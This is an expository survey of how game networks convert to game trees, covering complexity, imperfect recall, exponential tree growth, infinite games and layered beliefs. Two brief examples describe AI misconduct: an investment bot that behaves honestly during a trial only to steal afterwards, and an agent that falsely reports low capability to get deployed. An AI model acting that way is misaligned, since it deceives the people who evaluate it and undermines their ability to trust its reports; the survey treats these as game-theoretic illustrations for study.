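| Does an equilibrium exist? | NEXPTIME-hard | NEXPTIME-complete without chance variables |

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", and coNP is the same for "no". The superscript PP means that the check may also require difficult probability calculations. These are quick when the graph has small treewidth, meaning that it is close to being a tree. For NEXPTIME, even checking a proof can take exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the third question in general.

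Forgetting causes only part of this difficulty. Checking an equilibrium is just as hard in networks with sufficient information, because the probability calculations remain. The answer to the third question, however, is always yes with sufficient recall.

Results for trees measure size by the number of nodes instead. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove that deciding whether a tree has an equilibrium in behavior strategies, up to a very small error, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so checking a proposed "yes" can itself require solving an NP problem. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and even if one player has perfect recall. If both have perfect recall, a computer can solve such games in polynomial time.

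Carminati and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar result for zero-sum games in which both players forget. Finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for behavior strategies and Δ₂ᴾ-complete for mixed ones. Problems in Δ₂ᴾ can be solved in polynomial time with a solver for NP problems, so mixed strategies are probably easier here. Carminati and colleagues assume that all nodes in an information set have the same depth, which the standard conversion guarantees if the modeler keeps chance nodes with a single branch.

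They also give a method for solving these games. It replaces the forgetful player with one who has perfect recall and keeps track of the nodes that play might have reached. The new game can be exponentially larger, but a graph that merges repeated situations is often much smaller. For a tree with N nodes and at most b options per move, its size is at most on the order of

N · (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹

where k measures how much information the player can forget. With two options and k = 3, the factor is 3⁴ = 81. In experiments the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low.

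The difficulty of finding an optimal strategy also depends on what a player forgets. In *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) consider players who forget only their own moves but remember everything they learned from chance. The shooter forgets only her own move, while the player in the coin game forgets a chance event. A single player who forgets only her own moves can find an optimal strategy in polynomial time, whereas the problem is NP-complete for forgetful players in general, even without absent-mindedness. Gimbert and colleagues also show how to turn any game without absent-mindedness into an equivalent one in which players forget only their own moves. Sometimes reordering the moves is enough, but in the worst case the new game is exponentially larger.

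In practice, we may have to settle for a strategy that isn't optimal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 one-player problems. The commercial solver Gurobi, which looks for a global optimum, failed on all but very small ones. Regret matching algorithms quickly found strategies that no small adjustment would improve, often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods, but such strategies can still be worse than the global optimum.

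### Modeling mistake or real feature?

Perfect recall is a common assumption in game theory, partly because it makes games much easier to analyze. Someone who takes it for granted would see a missing memory arrow as a mistake in the network. Berker and colleagues add the practical objection that human forgetfulness is hard to model, because it's hard to predict what people will forget and when.

A player in a game can represent more than one person. Two bridge partners want the same outcome but hold different cards, so a modeler can treat them as one player who knows only the hand of the partner whose turn it is. This player "forgets" that hand when the turn passes to the other partner. Adding memory arrows would be a mistake because it would let the partners see each other's cards.

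Forgetting can also be deliberate. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) mention a driving assistant that has to judge a driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about the driver. Poker programs discard unimportant details of earlier rounds so that they can model the current one in more detail. Gimbert and colleagues also see imperfect recall as a way to represent players with limited memory.

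Researchers disagree about which strategies to allow such players. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) favors behavior strategies, on the grounds that coordinating choices across information sets already requires memory. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) exclude mixed strategies for the same reason. This argument is convincing for the shooter, who would have to remember the result of her coin toss and could just as well remember her first choice, but it is less convincing for a team. Carminati and colleagues use mixed strategies for teams that can agree on a plan before the game, and behavior strategies for teams whose members randomize independently.

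More memory can hurt a player. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice can let an investment bot manage her money after a free trial. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly, because trying to steal would probably expose it during the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both profit. If the bot has perfect recall, it can behave well during the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice expects this and walks away, which leaves both worse off.

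## Counting the nodes: why the tree grows exponentially

Giving a player more memory adds arrows to the network but no nodes to the tree. Adding another variable to the splitting set multiplies the size of the tree.

### The number of leaves

Suppose the splitting set contains k variables, and the j-th has mⱼ values. The root has m₁ branches, each of those leads to m₂ more, and so on, so the number of leaves is

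L = m₁ · m₂ · … · mₖ

This gives 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 leaves for the hiring game and 2⁴ = 16 for the Tree Killer game. The order of the variables changes the shape of the tree but not the number of leaves. If every variable has at least two values, the leaves outnumber the other nodes, so L is a fair measure of the tree's size. With two values each, ten variables give 1,024 leaves, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion.

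The formula is exact before the modeler deletes impossible branches and only an upper limit afterwards. For example, a perfectly reliable report of an earlier move adds a level to the tree but no leaves, because only one value of the report is possible at each node.

### Where the copies come from

A variable's table in the network has one row for each combination of its parents' values. In the tree, it has one node for each combination of values of all the variables placed before it, whether or not they are its parents. If all its parents come earlier, the number of nodes for each row is the product of the numbers of values of the earlier variables that are not parents.

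Suppose twenty players choose between two options at the same moment. The last player in the order has a decision with no parents and a single context, but in the tree it becomes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 nodes, one for each way the other nineteen could have chosen. All of these nodes belong to one information set, so the player makes only one choice. Chance variables are copied in a similar way, with the same probabilities written out at every copy.

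### Variables that do not count

Koller and Milch point out that the tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions and the number of chance variables that at least one player observes. The splitting set can leave out the other chance variables. For example, if a network has four two-way decisions and 1,000 two-way chance variables, and the players observe only three of those variables, the smallest tree has 2⁷ = 128 leaves. The other 997 variables affect only the numbers on its branches and leaves.

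An observed variable enlarges the tree even if it is useless. In a simpler version of Milch and Koller's story about the movie star avoiding a robot, the two each choose a restaurant only once. Both can see which of the two restaurants has the prettier sign, although neither cares about signs. Including the sign doubles the number of leaves from four to eight.

The modeler can't remove just one of the two arrows from the sign. If the robot might respond to the sign, the star has a reason to look at it, and vice versa. Removing both is safe, in that every Nash equilibrium of the smaller network is also an equilibrium of the original. If the star ignores the sign, the robot gains nothing by looking. Milch and Koller give an algorithm that finds such reductions by deleting all the observation arrows and then restoring the ones that matter. The algorithm can lose equilibria in which players use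 an irrelevant observation to coordinate, and in some games every player prefers the lost equilibrium.

### Building along a road

Koller and Milch's main example of the difference in size is a game in which a road advances from north to south through undeveloped country. Along the road, n landowners have bought plots in rows of two, one on each side. When the road reaches a plot, its owner decides what to build. The owner's payoff depends on that building, on private information about what the land is suitable for, and on the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road. Before deciding, the owner sees the two buildings in the row immediately to the north, but nothing further north, and doesn't know what the neighbor across the road will build.

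Suppose there are three types of building, and the private information has two values. A decision then has at most three parents and

2 · 3 · 3 = 18

contexts. Owners in the first row have only two contexts, since there is nothing to the north of them. Each payoff has at most five parents, and its table has at most 2 · 3⁴ = 162 rows. These limits don't depend on n, so each new row of plots adds the same amount to the network.

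The tree has to branch on n pieces of private information and n buildings, which gives 2ⁿ · 3ⁿ = 6ⁿ leaves.

| Landowners | Payoff entries in the network | Information sets | Leaves of the tree | Nodes in each information set of the last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 216 | 40 | 1,296 | 24 |
| 6 | 540 | 76 | 46,656 | 864 |
| 10 | 1,188 | 148 | 60,466,176 | 1,119,744 |
| 20 | 2,808 | 328 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 6.8 × 10¹³ |

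With ten landowners, each leaf has ten payoffs, so the tree contains more than 600 million payoff entries. The network represents the same information with 1,188 payoff entries.

The number of information sets grows only linearly, as 18n − 32, because there is one for each context, but the sets get larger. The last decision has 6ⁿ/3 nodes, split evenly into 18 sets of 6ⁿ/54. With ten landowners, each of these sets contains more than a million histories that the last landowner to build can't tell apart, so that landowner's rule needs only 18 entries.

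In their experiments, Koller and Milch give the private information three values as well. This makes 27 contexts and 3²ⁿ leaves, so the tree still grows exponentially with n.

The decision rules are small because the landowners have a limited view. In a variant by Milch and Koller, owners see every building to the north. With three-valued private information, an owner in row k then has 3²ᵏ⁻¹ contexts, or 19,683 in the fifth row. Like memory arrows, these extra observations don't change the number of leaves in the tree. The payoff tables also stay the same, but the decision rules grow exponentially with k.

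Milch and Koller's algorithm also finds a safe reduction here. Two owners who face each other see the same buildings, and each wants to predict the other, so neither can ignore the distant rows while the other still responds to them. But if both ignore those rows, neither has a reason to start considering them. The reduction again leaves each decision with at most three parents and 27 contexts.

### Is the growth unavoidable?

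Exponential growth is unavoidable in the trees that Koller and Milch's procedure builds, because every path assigns a value to every variable in the splitting set. They call the growth "unavoidable in a tree representation", but a tree that only has to preserve the players' strategies and expected payoffs can sometimes be much smaller.

*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* describes a simpler version of the road game, in which all the landowners build at once and have no private information. In this version, each payoff depends on at most four buildings, so each payoff table has at most 3⁴ = 81 rows. But the standard tree for 20 landowners has 3²⁰ leaves, about 3.5 billion.

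Another tree for the same game starts with chance picking one of the 20 landowners, each with probability 1/20, and nobody learns the result. The tree then branches only on the buildings that affect the chosen landowner's payoff. At each leaf, that landowner gets 20 times the original payoff and everyone else gets 0. The factor of 20 makes up for the probability of 1/20, so every strategy profile gives every landowner the same expected payoff as before, and the Nash equilibria are the same. This tree has at most 20 · 81 = 1,620 leaves.

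However, no path in this tree describes a complete play, so we can't use it to calculate, for example, the probability that all 20 landowners build factories. The trick also fails for the original road game. An owner in the last row cares about the building across the road, which depends on the row before it, and so on back to the first row. Every private signal and every decision is therefore an ancestor of that owner's payoff, and the branch for that payoff again has 6ⁿ leaves.

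In some games no tree of any kind is small. Let n players secretly choose heads or tails, and let everyone get 1 if the number of heads is even and −1 if it is odd. The network can stay compact, with a chain of chance variables that record whether the number of heads so far is even. If player i chooses heads with probability pᵢ, the expected payoff is

(1 − 2p₁) · (1 − 2p₂) · … · (1 − 2pₙ)

Take any tree with this expected payoff in which each player has one information set, with heads and tails as the options, and moves at most once on each path. Every leaf contributes one term to the expected payoff, namely its own payoff multiplied by the probabilities along its path. Sort these terms by what player n does on the path: heads, tails or nothing. The largest group contains at least a third of the terms, and we can eliminate it:

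- If it is the "heads" group, set pₙ = 0.
- If it is the "tails" group, set pₙ = 1.
- If it is the "nothing" group, take the expected payoff at pₙ = 0 and subtract the one at pₙ = 1. The terms without a move by player n cancel.

At most two thirds of the terms remain. Their sum is the same formula for the other n − 1 players, multiplied by 1, −1 or 2. After we repeat this for every player, at most (2/3)ⁿ · L terms are left, and they still add up to something other than 0. At least one term must therefore remain, which means that

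L ≥ (3/2)ⁿ

For 100 players, this is about 4 × 10¹⁷ leaves, while the network has only a few hundred variables with tiny tables.

The argument applies only to trees, where paths never meet again after they separate. If they could meet, each player would need only two nodes, one for an even number of heads so far and one for an odd number. The graphs of Carminati and colleagues are compact because they merge repeated situations in this way.

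### When the tree is smaller than the network

The network has no advantage if most combinations of moves never occur. Hammond and colleagues mention games in which one path stops immediately while another continues for several moves.

Suppose Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, for at most 20 moves, and the game ends when someone stops. A tree drawn directly has 20 decision nodes and 21 leaves. In a network, every variable has a value in every play, so the modeler has to include all 20 decisions even for plays that end at the first move. If each payoff has all 20 decisions as parents, its table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. Half of those rows have a stop at the first move, and they all contain the same payoff.

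Koller and Milch say that a "naive" network for such a game can be exponentially larger than the tree. Storing each table as a tree solves this problem. To look up a payoff, one first checks whether the first player stopped. If so, the payoff is listed there; if not, one checks the second move, and so on. The table now has 21 entries instead of a million. According to Hammond and colleagues, a network with tree-shaped tables never takes more space than the game tree and often takes exponentially less.

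Ordinary tables can also work if the modeler adds a chance variable after each move to record whether the game is still running, and gives each move its own payoff variable. Each of these new variables has only two parents, so the network grows linearly with the number of moves.

Neither repair makes the *converted* tree small. The standard conversion branches on every decision, including those after the game has ended, and deleting impossible chance branches doesn't remove those decisions. Someone who turned the 21-leaf tree into a network and back would get more than a million leaves unless they also pruned the meaningless decisions.

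Games in which the order of moves varies cause a similar problem. In one version of matching pennies, a coin toss decides who goes first, and the other player sees the first penny before choosing. A direct tree for this game has eight leaves. A network can avoid a cycle by using four decisions, one for each player in each role, but in each play two of them are meaningless. Branching on the toss and all four decisions gives 32 leaves. Hammond and colleagues accept that trees are more natural for dependencies that change direction. Koller and Milch hoped for an extended network that would combine the strengths of networks and trees.

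### Strategies can outnumber leaves

The oldest general method for solving a game uses the strategic form, also called the normal form, rather than using the tree directly. The strategic form is a table with one cell for each combination of the players' complete deterministic plans. In the hiring game, the worker and the firm have four plans each, so the table has 16 cells, twice the number of leaves in the tree. In the Tree Killer game, Bob has 2² = 4 plans. Alice has two options for the poison and two for the patio in each of four contexts, which gives her 2 · 2⁴ = 32 plans. The table therefore has 4 · 32 = 128 cells, while the tree has 16 leaves.

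The number of plans is a product over information sets, while the number of leaves is a product over variables. A single decision with d options and n binary parents has d^(2ⁿ) deterministic rules, but a tree that branches only on that decision and its parents has d · 2ⁿ leaves. With d = 2 and n = 5, there are about four billion rules and 64 leaves. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* concludes that algorithms whose running time is exponential in the number of strategies are impractical for all but the smallest networks.

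The strategic form and the tree differ in size because players observe earlier moves. If twenty players choose simultaneously between two options without observing anything, each has one information set and two plans, so the strategic form has 2²⁰ cells and the tree has 2²⁰ leaves.

In the road game with n landowners and two-valued private information, the strategic form has 3^(18n − 32) cells. With four landowners, the tree has 1,296 leaves and the strategic form has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ cells. Each additional landowner multiplies the leaves by 6 and the cells by 3¹⁸, or about 387 million. Koller and Milch report 6,561 leaves and about 4.7 × 10²⁷ cells for their own version with four landowners, although their formula gives 3⁶⁰ cells, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸.

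### The sequence form

Most of the strategic form is redundant, because a plan specifies choices at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out. The sequence form avoids this redundancy by describing a strategy with one number for each sequence of the player's own moves, where the sequence includes the information set at which the player made each move. The number is the product of the probabilities the player assigns to those moves, leaving out the probabilities of moves by chance and the other players.

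Take Alice's behavior strategy from the example for Kuhn's theorem. She poisons the tree with probability 3/4, and builds the patio only after poisoning it, with probability 2/3. Her complete sequences have these weights:

| Alice's first move | What she sees | Builds | Doesn't build |
|---|---|---|---|
| poison | doctor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| poison | no doctor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| no poison | doctor | 0 | 1/4 |
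| no poison | no doctor | 0 | 1/4 |

The weights add up to 2, not 1, because Alice doesn't choose whether the doctor visits, so the weights cover both cases in full. They must satisfy linear conditions: each "poison" row must add up to 3/4, the probability of poisoning, and each "no poison" row to 1/4. Eight numbers therefore describe Alice's strategy, whereas a mixed strategy needs a weight for each of her 32 plans.

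With perfect recall, we can recover the behavior strategy from these weights using the same division as in Kuhn's proof. Each leaf belongs to exactly one complete sequence of each player, so a player never has more complete sequences than the tree has leaves. The size of the description is at most linear in the size of the tree, while the number of plans can be exponential in it.

That is a great improvement if the tree is small enough to write down. If it isn't, the payoffs are still a problem. In the sequence form, player i's expected payoff is

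EUᵢ = Σ_z uᵢ(z) · c(z) · σ₁(z) · … · σₙ(z)

where z runs over all the leaves, c(z) is the product of the chance probabilities on the path to z, and σₖ(z) is the weight of player k's sequence there. In the road game with ten landowners, each owner moves once, so the sequences correspond to a context and a building. There are 3 · 148 = 444 of them for all ten players together. But the sum for each owner's expected payoff has 60,466,176 terms.

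Each payoff in the network depends on at most five variables, so a modeler can calculate the expected payoff from their joint probabilities. Inference on the network can often find these probabilities without listing the leaves, which avoids the sum. *A Continuation Method* combines this kind of inference with the sequence form.

### Size is not difficulty

A game can be easy to solve even if its tree is huge. Suppose each landowner's payoff depends only on their own building and whether it suits their land. The conversion still produces 6ⁿ leaves, but each owner can solve their own problem separately by comparing three payoffs for each of the two values of their private information. For ten landowners, that makes 60 payoffs in all.

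Whether an algorithm counts as fast also depends on the size of the representation. Two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If the input is a network whose tree is exponentially larger, building that tree and running the same algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the network.

Even a compact network can represent a game that is hard to analyze. *A Continuation Method* proves that deciding whether a network has more than one Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This holds even if each player makes a single choice between two options without observing anything, and no variable has more than five parents. The proof turns the variables of a standard logic puzzle into players in a game, so the difficulty comes from adding players who interact only locally, as they do along the road.

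## When the tree becomes infinite

The tree for 20 landowners is far too large to draw, but it is finite. Hammond and colleagues assume by default that every variable has finitely many values, and the networks so far have had finitely many variables. Many standard games break one of these assumptions. A firm that sets a quantity can choose any number in a range, so its node has infinitely many branches. Two players who repeat a game with no last round create paths that never reach a leaf. These problems affect different steps of the construction:

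| Step | A variable has infinitely many values | Play never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the splitting set | no change | the set is infinite |
| 2. Order the variables | no change | works if each variable has finitely many ancestors |
| 3. Branch | infinitely many branches at a node | infinitely many levels |
| 4. Label the nodes | no change | no change |
| 5. Find the chance probabilities | may need probability densities | no change |
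| 6. Find the payoffs | sums may become integrals | needs a payoff for each endless path |

The rule for information sets stays the same in both cases.

### Prices, quantities and offers

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) discusses the Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much of the same good to produce. Suppose production costs nothing, the quantities q₁ and q₂ are each between 0 and 1/2, and the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. If the firms choose simultaneously, the firm placed second in the tree has infinitely many nodes, one for each quantity the first firm could have chosen, and they all belong to one information set. In the only equilibrium, both firms produce 1/3 and earn 1/9.

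An arrow from the first decision to the second splits the second firm's information set into infinitely many sets of one node each. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first firm then produces 1/2 and the second produces 1/4. Their profits are 1/8 and 1/16, so the second firm would be better off if it could not observe the first firm's output.

The difficulties begin when chance or a player randomizes over a range. At most k values can each have probability 1/k or more, so the values with positive probability can be put in a list. A range contains more numbers than even an infinite list can hold. No rule can therefore meet step 5's requirement that every option have positive probability, and the ratio Pr(c, n) / Pr(n) becomes 0/0 at most nodes.

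As before, the modeler doesn't need the ratio if the chance variable's parents are all on the path. Otherwise densities have to take the place of probabilities. Take the earlier betting game about a hidden cause T, but replace its two signals with a single signal S between 0 and 1. The density of S is 2s if T is 1 and 2(1 − s) if T is 0. Averaging the two densities gives 1, so the chance node for S has a uniform distribution. After the signal s,

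Pr(T = 1 | s) = (1/2 · 2s) / 1 = s

A correct bet still pays 1 and a wrong one −1, so the payoff at the leaf for betting is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. The player should bet when s is above 1/2, and the value of the game is the integral of 2s − 1 from 1/2 to 1, which is 1/4.

Strategies need a restriction too, as *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* illustrates with a bargaining game. Ann offers Bob a share between 0 and 1, and Bob sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. A deterministic rule for Bob is the set of offers he accepts. If Ann draws her offer uniformly, the probability of a deal is the length of that set, which is 0.7 if Bob accepts everything from 0.3 upwards. But some sets are so irregular that they have no length, and if Bob used one of them, Ann's expected payoff wouldn't exist. The usual solution is to allow only measurable rules, for which these probabilities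 always exist. Players who judge strategies by their worst outcome don't need this restriction, because they don't calculate an average.

### A game with no equilibrium

Suppose two players each name a whole number. The player with the higher number gets 1 and the other gets −1, and both get 0 if the numbers are equal. The tree has one node for the first player and an infinite information set for the second. Every step of the construction works, and each pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in the network and in the tree.

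However, the game has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players randomize. Whatever distribution one player uses, for any small ε the other player can name a number so high that the first player reaches it with probability less than ε. This gives the other player an expected payoff of more than 1 − 2ε. In an equilibrium, both players would have to get at least this much for every ε, so both would get 1. But their payoffs always add up to 0. The same argument rules out approximate equilibria in which each player could gain less than 1 by deviating.

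Nash's existence theorem therefore doesn't extend to all infinite games. The conversion still matches the equilibria of the network with those of the tree, but here neither has any. Limiting the size of the numbers doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. If the players may name only numbers strictly between 0 and 1, either can still get as close to a certain win as they like. If they may also name 1, the game has an equilibrium in which both name it.

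A game with simultaneous moves has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player chooses from a range that includes its endpoints and payoffs vary continuously with the choices. The Cournot game satisfies both conditions. Continuity also matters for refinements such as trembling-hand perfection, whose definition for finite games gives every option a positive probability. Definitions for infinite games typically assume continuous payoffs, according to *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025), which proposes one that also covers discontinuous payoffs.

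### Rounding values to a grid

A modeler can avoid infinitely many branches by allowing only certain values, such as multiples of 0.1. This works well if payoffs change gradually. Suppose changing a player's choice by d changes that player's payoff by at most K · d, whatever the others do. If the allowed values form a grid with spacing h, every number in the range is within h/2 of a grid point, so in an equilibrium of the rounded game no player can gain more than K · h/2 by choosing a value off the grid.

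In the Cournot game K is 1, so a grid with spacing 0.1 guarantees an error of at most 0.05. The actual error is smaller. If both firms produce 0.3, each earns 0.12, and the best deviation, to 0.35, earns 0.1225, a gain of only 0.0025. But the grid also adds equilibria. A firm whose rival produces 0.3 earns 0.12 from either 0.3 or 0.4, so the rounded game has three equilibria without randomization, (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3), while the original game has only one.

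Rounding is less reliable when payoffs jump. In the whole-number game, a cap at 1,000 produces an equilibrium in which both players name 1,000, and a higher cap moves the equilibrium to the new cap. In the bargaining game, suppose Bob accepts offers of 0.3 or more. Ann should offer 0.3 and keep 0.7, but if offers must be multiples of 0.25, her best offer is 0.5. The bound above doesn't apply because Bob's response makes Ann's payoff jump at 0.3.

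A grid can also remove information. A player who sees a coin, chooses a quantity, and later remembers only the quantity can record the coin by choosing 0.5 after heads and 0.5001 after tails. This barely lowers the player's payoff. On a grid with spacing 0.1, the two quantities must differ by at least 0.1, so recording the coin lowers the payoff much more.

The tree can still be very large after the values are rounded. With steps of 0.01 from 0 to 1, each variable has 101 values, so four variables give more than 100 million leaves.

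### Matching pennies without a last round

Suppose Even and Odd play matching pennies repeatedly and see both pennies after each round. Each round adds two decisions to the network and multiplies the number of histories by four, so T rounds have 2T decisions and 4ᵀ histories.

If there is no last round, the modeler can still list the decisions in order, because each has finitely many ancestors. This doesn't work for every infinite network. For example, the network … → D₃ → D₂ → D₁ has no cycle, but every variable has a parent, so step 2 can't begin.

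In the repeated game, every node is finitely many moves from the root and has a finite label, so steps 3 to 5 work as before. Step 6 fails because there are no leaves. The modeler needs a formula that assigns a payoff to each endless play, and the usual choice is a discounted total:

Uᵢ = uᵢ,₁ + δ · uᵢ,₂ + δ² · uᵢ,₃ + …

Here uᵢ,ₜ is player i's payoff in round t, and the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. The payoff in round t depends only on the first t rounds, so the modeler can calculate its expected value from a finite tree, then add up the discounted values over all rounds to get the expected total. Adding up over whole plays doesn't work if, for example, both players toss a fair coin in every round, because each endless play then has probability 0.

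Another possible formula is the long-run average payoff, but it doesn't always exist. If a player wins one round, loses the next two, wins the next four, loses the next eight and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and −1/3.

Discounting lets the modeler cut the tree off. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.9, the rounds after the 50th change a player's total by at most

0.9⁵⁰ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.05

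The total itself can be as high as 10. The truncated tree is finite, but it has 4⁵⁰ leaves, or about 10³⁰. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 66 rounds and about 5 × 10³⁹ leaves. If payoffs are long-run averages, truncation doesn't work, because the first 50 rounds have no effect on the average.

An equilibrium of the truncated game is nearly an equilibrium of the endless one, whatever the players do after round 50. No player can increase their payoff from the first 50 rounds by deviating. The later rounds add between about −0.05 and 0.05 to a player's total, so deviating can increase that part by at most about 0.10.

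Truncation can also destroy exact equilibria. Suppose that in each round two players decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 1/2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1/2 and the other gets 1. In the endless game, both players can cooperate until someone stops, then never cooperate again. A player who stops gains 1/2 once but loses 1/2 in every later round, a loss worth 4.5 at that moment. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium in which each player's total is 5.

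With exactly 50 rounds, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last one. Cooperating in round 49 therefore can't preserve any later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so players who follow an equilibrium never cooperate and both get 0. The cooperative strategies are still very close to an equilibrium, because a player's most profitable deviation, not cooperating in round 50, gains only 1/2 · 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.003. A solver that computes exact equilibria of the truncated game will miss cooperation, but one with an error tolerance of 0.003 may find it.

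### Which infinite trees define a game

A payoff for every endless play is useful only if the players' strategies determine which play occurs. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, look for the trees that guarantee this. They consider strategies without randomization, treat chance as another player, and set three requirements:

- Every play results from some combination of strategies.
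- Every combination of strategies results in some play.
- No combination results in more than one play.

The first always holds under their definition of a game, which excludes absent-mindedness. The other two can fail.

One of their examples is a countdown with no first number. A player first decides whether to stop or enter the countdown. At each number t from 2 upwards, the player either stops or continues to t − 1, and the game ends at 1. Suppose the player's strategy is to enter and then stop at every number. Play can't end at 5, because the player must have continued at 6 to get there. The same is true of every other number, so the strategy has no outcome. The nodes inside this tree are arranged like the variables in the network … → D₃ → D₂ → D₁.

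Continuous time causes the same problem. Suppose a player chooses 0 or 1 at every moment t ≥ 0, knowing all earlier choices. One strategy is to choose 1 at time 0, and after that to choose 0 if all earlier choices were 1, and 1 otherwise. No play fits this strategy. If the player chooses only 1 during some stretch starting at time 0, they break the rule, which requires a 0 during that stretch. If there is no such stretch, then every moment after time 0 has an earlier 0, so the rule requires 1 at all of them, which would create such a stretch.

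The second strategy is to choose 1 as long as all earlier choices were 1, and 0 otherwise. For any time r, the player can choose 1 up to and including r and 0 afterwards. This follows the rule because at each moment after r, some earlier choice was already 0. A different play therefore fits the strategy for every r, and the strategy doesn't determine which one occurs.

In discrete time, each strategy produces exactly one outcome. The first gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, … and the second gives 1 forever. A modeler who replaces continuous time with small steps therefore gets no sign that the original strategy had either no outcome or infinitely many.

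Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that a tree meets all three requirements exactly when it satisfies two conditions. First, any collection of nodes along a path must have an earliest node. The countdown and continuous time both violate this because neither has a first node after the start. Second, if a node follows an endless run of decisions and has no node immediately before it, every play still open after that run must pass through it. Without this second condition, plays could separate without anyone choosing between them.

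Neither condition limits the number of branches, so the Cournot game satisfies both. Repeated games do too, as do almost all other games in the literature. The exceptions are games in continuous time. *Discrete Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2016) describes a simpler class of trees in which every decision is finitely many steps from the root, even if play never ends. The conversion produces such a tree whenever the modeler can number the variables 1, 2, 3 and so on. A game can be playable without a tree of this kind. In one model of "long cheap talk", players exchange infinitely many messages and then make a decision, and its tree also satisfies both conditions.

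### Kuhn's theorem in infinite games

In *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964), Robert Aumann extended Kuhn's theorem on perfect recall to games with infinitely many stages, a continuum of options at each stage, or both. The first obstacle is defining a mixed strategy. In a finite game, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each complete plan. But in the bargaining game, each of Bob's plans is a set of offers, and there is no workable way to define probabilities over all the sets he might use.

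Aumann's solution is to let the player draw a random number w between 0 and 1 before play and follow a plan that depends on w. For example, Bob could accept every offer of at least w, which means he accepts an offer x with probability x. The equivalent behavior strategy is to look at the offer x and then accept it with probability x.

The second obstacle is that the formula in Kuhn's proof divides by the total weight of the plans that lead to an information set, and this weight can be 0. Suppose a firm draws w uniformly, produces the quantity w in the first year, and expands in the second year if w is above 1/2. Each quantity has probability 0, so the formula gives 0/0. The right behavior strategy is still clear, since a firm that remembers its quantity can expand exactly when it was above 1/2. For infinite trees in general, the proof replaces the division with a conditional probability distribution.

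Aumann's conditions make these distributions available. The player must have perfect recall, strategies must be measurable, and options and observations must come from well-behaved spaces, such as finite sets, lists and ranges of numbers. Play may be endless, but its stages must form a sequence.

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* uses the same idea with a separate random number for each decision. Each decision may depend on all of the player's numbers under a mixed strategy, but only on its own number under a behavior strategy. The paper also proves a converse, that the equivalence requires perfect recall. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* shows that in large games without absent-mindedness, mixed strategies are at least as powerful as behavior strategies, even if players forget things.

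None of these results guarantees an equilibrium. Both players in the whole-number game have perfect recall, since each moves only once.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A game can also be infinite because of what players believe about each other. In an example from Foxabbott and colleagues, an AI agent mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities. A full description of this game includes what the human believes about the agent's beliefs, what the agent believes about the human's beliefs, and so on without end.

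Foxabbott and colleagues represent this endless hierarchy with two models, each consisting of a network and a statement of which model each player believes in. In the true model, the human believes in the true model and the agent believes in the mistaken one. In the mistaken model, both players believe in the mistaken model. Following these beliefs from model to model gives every level of the hierarchy.

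In both networks, the agent's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The agent knows its capability and reports it, truthfully or not, and the human then decides whether to deploy the agent. The agent gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. In the true network, the human sees the capability and gets 1 for deploying an honest agent and −5 for deploying a dishonest one. In the mistaken network, the human sees only the report and gets 1 for deploying a low-capability agent and −5 for deploying a high-capability one. In both networks, the human gets 0 for not deploying the agent.

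The agent may therefore always report low capability, expecting deployment every time. But the human actually deploys it only when the report is true, so the agent's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 instead of 1. This combination of strategies isn't a Nash equilibrium of either network alone.

The conversion uses the ordinary procedure to turn each network into a tree and keeps the players' beliefs alongside the trees. Here this gives two trees with eight leaves each instead of one infinite tree. A player's information sets can join nodes from different trees if the player has the same beliefs, observations and options at those nodes. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that the conversion preserves each player's expected payoff under that player's own beliefs, and therefore Nash equilibria.

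If all the players' beliefs came from a common prior probability distribution over the models, the modeler could combine the trees into one. Chance would choose a model at the root, and information sets would show what each player knows about the choice. The players here can't have a common prior. The agent gives the true model probability 0 whichever model is correct, so a common prior would also have to give it probability 0. But the human is certain of the true model.

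A Nash equilibrium in behavior strategies exists if there are finitely many models, all variables have finitely many values and every player has perfect recall. But Foxabbott and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is too weak for such games. The human is certain of the true model, so they expect to lose nothing by acting randomly in the mistaken one. In an equilibrium, the agent can therefore expect the human to behave irrationally, even though it has no reason to expect this.

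One alternative is to cut off the hierarchy at a finite depth. At the bottom level, a player treats everyone else's strategy as fixed and finds the best response. A player one level up uses that response as their prediction, and so on to the top.

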